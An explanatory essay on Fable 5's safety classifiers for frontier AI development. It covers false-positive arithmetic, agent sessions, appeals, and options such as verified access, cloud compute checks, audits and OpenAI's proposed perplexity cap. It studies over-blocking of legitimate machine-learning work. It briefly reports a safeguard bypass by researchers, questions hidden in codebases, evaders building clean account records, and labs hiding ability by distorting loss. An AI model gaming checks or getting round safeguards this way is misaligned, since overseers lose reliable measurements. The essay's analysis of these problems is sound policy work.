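Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent, and someone who finds a small gap in the classifier usually reaches only the harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

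In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four grades: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means attackers and defenders both need the skill. Anthropic wants to block the first two grades. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as testing encryption protocols for research, but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. Even benign work such as debugging can fall within the margin. Anthropic has published no such list for frontier development, so a developer can't tell whether training an embedder on 64 GPUs counts as a target, part of the margin or neither.

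When the requests a classifier targets are rare, adding a margin blocks more harmless requests for each extra target it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million requests include 300 that Anthropic wants to stop, and that lowering the threshold raises the share caught from 95% to 99%. That stops 12 more. If the same change raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, it also blocks about 2,000 more harmless requests, or about 167 for each extra catch.

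This trade-off may be justified when a single missed answer could help someone make a biological weapon. It is harder to justify for frontier development, where a missed answer saves a rival some engineering time and the fallback model would have given part of the help anyway. Still, Anthropic wrote in the revised system card that it had prioritized the "robustness and coverage" of its classifiers to launch Fable sooner. It promised to work on precision, the share of flags that are correct, after the launch.

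Anthropic has since greatly narrowed its biology classifier, which blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. If the new version still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable answer.

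Classifiers can also become stricter. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in June, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An engineer who loses access to Fable while fixing a reranker may therefore have triggered the cybersecurity classifier rather than the one for frontier development.

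### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags if its target is rare. Suppose that 300 requests in a million seek help with frontier development. A classifier that catches 95% of them makes 285 correct flags. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,700 requests. Only 285 of its roughly 1,285 flags, or 22%, are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate.

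| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 285 | 9,997 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 285 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 0.05% | 285 | 500 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 285 | 100 | 74% |

The 300 targets correspond to Anthropic's estimate for the hidden version, 0.03% of traffic. That estimate included any false positives, so the number of real targets may be lower. It also implies a false-positive rate below 0.1%, because a safeguard that acts on 300 requests in a million can't make more than 300 mistakes.

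The false-positive rate on machine-learning requests is more useful to an engineer than the overall rate, because a question about a recipe or a tax form will almost never set off this classifier. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests involve training or running models, and all 1,000 false flags fall on them. The classifier then flags about 5% of harmless machine-learning requests, fifty times its overall rate.

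A high error rate matters less when a flag only selects a conversation for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses for this. After each response, Claude writes a brief assessment of the conversation, with a priority score for human reviewers. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers can start with the highest scores and ignore most of the rest, but a classifier that blocked requests would interrupt all 10,000 conversations.

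### Two hundred calls in one session

A coding agent may call the model hundreds of times while it reads files, edits code and runs tests. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in 200 calls would be

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%.

Real calls aren't independent, because an agent usually resends much of the earlier conversation with each new call. If a file about distributed training triggers the classifier on call 40, the file is probably still in the conversation on call 41. Likewise, an agent that has made 50 calls about a codebase without a flag will probably make the next 50 without one.

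False flags therefore tend to come in runs. At a rate of 0.1%, sessions of 200 calls average 0.2 false flags each. If the flags come in runs of 20, only 1% of sessions contain any, compared with 18% if each flag were independent. But a team that works on the same code every day may trigger the classifier repeatedly. Falling back to a weaker model after the first flag would end the run, though the agent would then finish the job without Fable.

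The classifiers must check files and search results as well as the user's messages, because attackers can hide a question inside a codebase. This means the user may not have written the text that causes a flag. An agent fixing a travel app's search feature might open the manual for a training library, or find a paper on pretraining while looking up an error message. It collects more of this material the longer it works.

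Tests of Fable 5 suggest that flags cluster by task. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, and varying rates on other tests, so an average would have described none of them well.

### What users and Anthropic have reported

There is little public evidence about false flags on machine-learning work. The clearest case is the user who was checking the mathematics in a published paper in June. Complaints about Fable's classifiers often concern other subjects. Osmani, a software engineer, thought the "false-positive radius" around flagged queries was too wide and gave the example of a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data, but the biology classifier is the more likely cause of that false positive.

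A user-run test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test included no questions on machine learning, and with only 15 questions per subject, finding none blocked doesn't rule out a problem. A classifier that blocks 18% of the questions in a subject would block none in a sample of 15 about one time in twenty.

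The share of traffic that the visible version flags is also uncertain. The revised system card's section on the safeguard doesn't give a figure for it. Noqta, a technology website, applies a circulating figure of 0.05% to the hidden version, for which Anthropic's own estimate was 0.03%. Anthropic published a rate of 0.05% in January, but for the weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5. Even if 0.05% is right for the visible version, it includes both correct and mistaken flags. At that rate, a million requests would produce 500 flags, of which 215 would be wrong if 285 were correct, and at least 400 would be wrong if only 100 of the requests were real targets.

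Anthropic's most direct statement about accuracy, which concerns billing, is on its help page for the Fable models. The page lists biology, distillation and frontier development as the categories where false-positive rates are "lowest as of September 2026". The only other category on the page is cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine tasks. This shows only that frontier development has a lower false-positive rate than cybersecurity, where false positives are common. Anthropic gives no number and doesn't specify whether it measured mistakes as a share of all harmless requests or of harmless machine-learning requests.

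The statement also depends on what counts as a mistake, because a classifier can follow a broad rule almost perfectly and still interfere with ordinary work. If the constitution restricts all distributed training infrastructure, a flag on a small company's 64-GPU embedder is correct by Anthropic's definition, though the company would call it an error. Biology is on the list of accurate categories even though Anthropic intends to block a large fraction of dual-use queries there, many of them from legitimate researchers.

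Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit spares "the vast majority of coding and ML work", which could be true even if the classifier flagged 5% of harmless machine-learning requests. Anthropic hasn't published the constitution for frontier development, the share of real targets the classifier catches, or its error rate on ordinary training code. Without those two rates, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the classifier's flags are correct.

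### How to contest a flag

A user who thinks a flag is wrong can report it through the "Send feedback" option. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise a reply or a second decision on the request.

Anthropic asks for slightly different reports for different models. For Fable, it wants to hear from anyone whose legitimate work in a restricted area keeps getting blocked. The page for Opus 5 and 5.5 asks about requests that seem unrelated to any of the classifiers and about legitimate security work. Training an embedder is arguably related to the frontier-development classifier and isn't security work, so neither Opus description fits it well, though an engineer can still send a report.

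Anthropic's verification programmes don't cover model training, so a company that keeps triggering this classifier has to report the flags and wait for Anthropic to retrain the classifier.

User reports may also alert Anthropic when an engineer wrongly loses access to Fable, but a rival laboratory won't report that the classifier missed its request. Anthropic has to find those misses itself, partly by monitoring conversations afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's assessments of its own conversations have uncovered large-scale misuse since June that other methods had missed, and have helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

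## What could draw the line better?

The classifier's main limitation is that a request rarely shows who employs the engineer, how many chips the company has rented or what the finished model is for. Anthropic could get some of those facts from the customer, the account's history or a cloud provider. It could also keep the classifier and publish clearer examples of requests it should block. A different approach would limit the frontier laboratories rather than their customers' requests.

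### Verified access

Under verified access, a provider relaxes its limits for customers who prove who they are and what they do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists user verification and tiered access among the common protections for frontier models.

Anthropic runs two such programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program is for customers whose legitimate defensive work keeps triggering the cybersecurity classifiers. Under its Life Sciences Verification Program, approved organisations can use Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards for internal research and development. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a similar scheme for security work. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team.

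Approval doesn't always extend to the newest model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cyber programme, although organisations already approved for Opus 4.8 can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

Machine-learning researchers have no equivalent route at Anthropic. This may be because the industry classifies automated AI research differently from weapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum groups it with "advanced autonomous behavior threats", in which the model itself is the problem, but describes weapons and cyberattacks as things a malicious user might do with a model's help. Checking customers helps against malicious users but does little about a model that acts on its own. Anthropic's limit on frontier development, however, treats the customer as the source of the risk, so a programme for checking customers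 would fit it well.

A startup that trains rerankers could apply by describing its product, its backbone and the number of chips it normally uses. Anthropic could then raise the threshold at which the classifier flags that company's training code. For a founder who loses access to Fable twice a year, the application would probably take more time than it saved. It would be more useful to companies that train models every week, and to safety researchers who need a real pretraining pipeline.

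Verification could also bring the restriction closer to Anthropic's stated reason for it. If Anthropic approved customers based on their safeguards, a careful rival could earn full access. But the rival would have to show its plans to Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in turning it down. An independent assessor would be easier to trust with both the plans and the decision.

The main weakness is that approval goes to an organisation, whose work can change. A company approved to train embedding models in March may be pretraining a general-purpose LLM by December. Another weakness is that independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them.

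### Account signals

Anthropic says it is using "a range of account trust signals" to try to block fewer legitimate requests on Opus 5 and 5.5. It doesn't list the signals. Plausible ones include the account's age, its payment record and whether earlier requests were flagged.

Such information helps because a flag is more likely to be correct on some accounts than on others. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of frontier requests and 5% of harmless machine-learning requests. About 2% of flags are correct in a group of customers where one machine-learning request in 1,000 concerns frontier work, compared with about 83% in a group where one in five does. Anthropic could therefore require stronger evidence before it interrupts customers in the first group, and a startup with a long record of ordinary search work would benefit without filling in a form.

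Judging customers by their account history would put a startup that opened its account last month at a disadvantage. It has no record, and a one-person travel app may look more like a throwaway account than like Airbnb. Anthropic has good reason to be suspicious of new accounts, given the network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent ones, but that suspicion would also hurt small honest firms. A patient evader could also build up a clean record with ordinary work first.

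Using a customer's earlier requests, the most informative signal, would also reduce privacy, because Anthropic would have to keep those requests or at least a summary of them. Opus 5 is compatible with zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store a customer's requests and answers. A company that chose this arrangement to protect its code would give Anthropic less evidence that the code was harmless. If Anthropic doesn't publish the signals it uses, a customer can't tell whether a flag came from the request or from the account, or how to correct a mistaken judgement.

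### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents chips reveals the size of its training run to the cloud provider, even if it never tells Claude. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies run know-your-customer checks, like those banks run, on the customers who buy the most computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

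The provider can estimate a run's compute from its bills:

C ≈ chips × seconds × rated speed × share of that speed achieved.

An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Tencent's largest reranker, at 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP or less, would need at most about 1,500 H100-hours, or about $3,000 at $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 7 million hours and cost $14 million. A provider could easily tell the two apart without reading any code.

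A provider could use this information to clear customers as well as to report them. With the startup's permission, the provider could confirm to Anthropic that the startup's rentals had stayed below an agreed total, and Anthropic could then relax the classifier for that account.

The threshold would have to be lower than California's. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A check starting at 10^26 would therefore have missed most of the models whose capabilities prompted Anthropic's restriction. A threshold of 10^25 would still be more than 4,000 times the compute used to train Tencent's reranker.

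Even a well-chosen threshold can flag chips that are running a model for users rather than training one. A popular app that keeps 1,000 H100s busy for a year at the same speed uses about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without training anything. The provider would need to ask the customer or examine how the chips communicate before concluding that the customer is training a model.

The larger gap is that the richest laboratories don't need an outside provider. Google, for example, owns its data centres, so a check on rented chips would mostly cover mid-sized developers. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, who would see all of it only if they shared records. But Google and Amazon, which rent out chips, also develop AI models, so sharing records would show them how much their competitors were training.

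Compute is also a weaker guide than it used to be to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulation becomes more diffuse and complex once developers can push capabilities beyond what larger pretraining runs alone make possible. A new attention kernel or optimiser may also matter a great deal to a frontier laboratory but take very little compute to develop.

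### Published examples and outside audits

Anthropic could help small firms most easily by telling them where it thinks the line is. It has already sorted cybersecurity work into four grades, and its page on training with Claude's outputs names permitted and prohibited products. A similar list for model training might allow tuning any reranker or training an embedder on 64 GPUs, but restrict work on pretraining infrastructure for thousands of chips. Ready could check the list before starting a project.

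A list of example projects would help evaders much less than a list of prompts. A frontier laboratory that reads "tuning a reranker is allowed" learns only that it could claim to be doing that, which it could have guessed. Anyone willing to pay for requests that get refused can already probe the classifier directly.

The classifier may not follow the rule that a list describes. Anthropic could therefore turn each entry into test requests, run them whenever it retrains the classifier, and publish the share flagged. If all the tests were public, though, Anthropic could tune the classifier to pass them without fixing its errors on similar code. An outside auditor with a private set of tests would provide better evidence.

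The audit doesn't have to be large. Suppose an auditor writes 300 varied, harmless requests about training search models and the classifier flags none. If it wrongly flagged 1% of such requests, this result would occur only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. The auditor also needs requests that the classifier should stop, because otherwise a classifier that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. If the classifier catches 90 out of 100 of these, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

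Companies already have ways to let outsiders test safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum mentions external red teams (people hired to attack a system), access programmes for researchers and bug bounties. It also recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, and the separate tests would show which classifier is blocking ordinary training code. Red teams and bounties mostly look for attacks that get through, but Anthropic could also pay people to find work that is wrongly blocked.

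Written test requests are tidier than real sessions with coding agents. An auditor could sample real conversations inside Anthropic's systems, with customers' consent, but that brings back the privacy problem. An audit also measures agreement with Anthropic's rule, so it can't show whether the rule is too broad.

### Limits on the laboratories

All these measures still involve judging customers. In November, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to the companies at the frontier.

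OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models on 22 November and suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

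The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(next token)).

The average inside the brackets is the model's loss. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity. A laboratory would agree not to train a model below that minimum until the laboratory's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

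Such a rule would not affect a startup training a reranker. The startup begins with a model that another company pretrained, and training it to rank travel listings is unlikely to make it predict text better than every earlier model. An embedding model without a token-prediction head has no perplexity to measure. More importantly, the laboratory tests its own model on a fixed set of text, so nobody has to infer a customer's purpose from distributed-training code.

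Perplexity also reflects improvements in method, which a compute threshold ignores. Two laboratories that use the same 10^25 FLOP can get different losses if one has better data. This matters now because progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on a small set of text from its own codebase, so the exact ratio is less certain than the acceleration itself.

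### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build ever stronger successors). But he found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

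Loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined capability scale, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

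Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss might have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated this gap from open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose backbones had equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading laboratories, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap. The delay could be shorter, since laboratories would move people and chips into reinforcement learning once pretraining was off limits.

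Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and because −log 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. A less extreme version would be harder to spot. If a model gave a probability of 10^(−10) to tokens that make up 1% of the text, those tokens alone would add about 0.23 to its average loss. If OpenAI's figures use the same units, this increase would hide more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

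Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would need technical auditors who could read the training code and data. The auditors could also briefly train a suspect model to see whether its hidden ability returned. A shared test set would make models easier to compare, although models that split text into tokens differently would still need a common unit.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

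Larsen and colleagues add that laboratories could keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit later rose, or one company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability. The group still favours the proposal, because a delay gives more time and a first standard can be improved, but it would like the limit to cover research on new methods too.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants laboratories to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to the reason for Anthropic's restriction, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure, as Anthropic's risk reports have shown. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual scores.

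Kaplan suggested that these measures could support a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, a company that finishes training a model that could advance the frontier would wait for a period before using it internally to develop stronger AI. This is a temporary version of what Jeremy Howard asked for in June, when Anthropic restricted its customers but not itself. The proposal would affect models that already exist, because Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and the one from November scores well above Fable 5.2, as 机器之心 reported.

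So far these are proposals. Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

An agreement would not remove Anthropic's original worry either. A laboratory that signed could not use Claude's help to exceed the limit, so Anthropic would have less reason to withhold that help. But Anthropic is most concerned about developers without good safeguards, who may be the least likely to sign and could do harm with a model below the limit. An agreement would therefore be a better reason to narrow the classifier than to remove it.

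### How the options compare

For a firm like Ready's, published examples offer the most help for the least effort, and audits would show whether the examples can be trusted. Cloud records could show that a training run is ordinary, if customers agreed to share them. The limits on laboratories address frontier development most directly, but they depend on competitors agreeing to them.

| Option | Precision | Privacy | Ease of evasion | Burden on small firms |
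|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified access | Good until the customer's work changes | Customer discloses its identity and plans | Moderate; an approved customer can switch projects | Highest; application and waiting time |
| Account signals | Good for established customers, poor for new ones | Anthropic builds a profile of each account | Moderate; evaders can build a clean record | No paperwork, but new firms start with less trust |
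| Cloud-provider checks | Good for large rented runs, poor for kernels and small experiments | Provider shares usage totals, not code | Hard for one large renter, easy for owners of chips | Very low |
| Published examples | Clarify the rule but don't improve the classifier | No customer data | Slightly easier | Lower than now |
| Outside audits | Reveal errors so that Anthropic can correct them | Good with written tests, weaker with real conversations | Little effect | None |
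| Limits on laboratories | Good if they cover ability after all training, poor if they cover loss alone | Laboratories share internal results; customers share nothing | Easy without auditors, harder with them | None |
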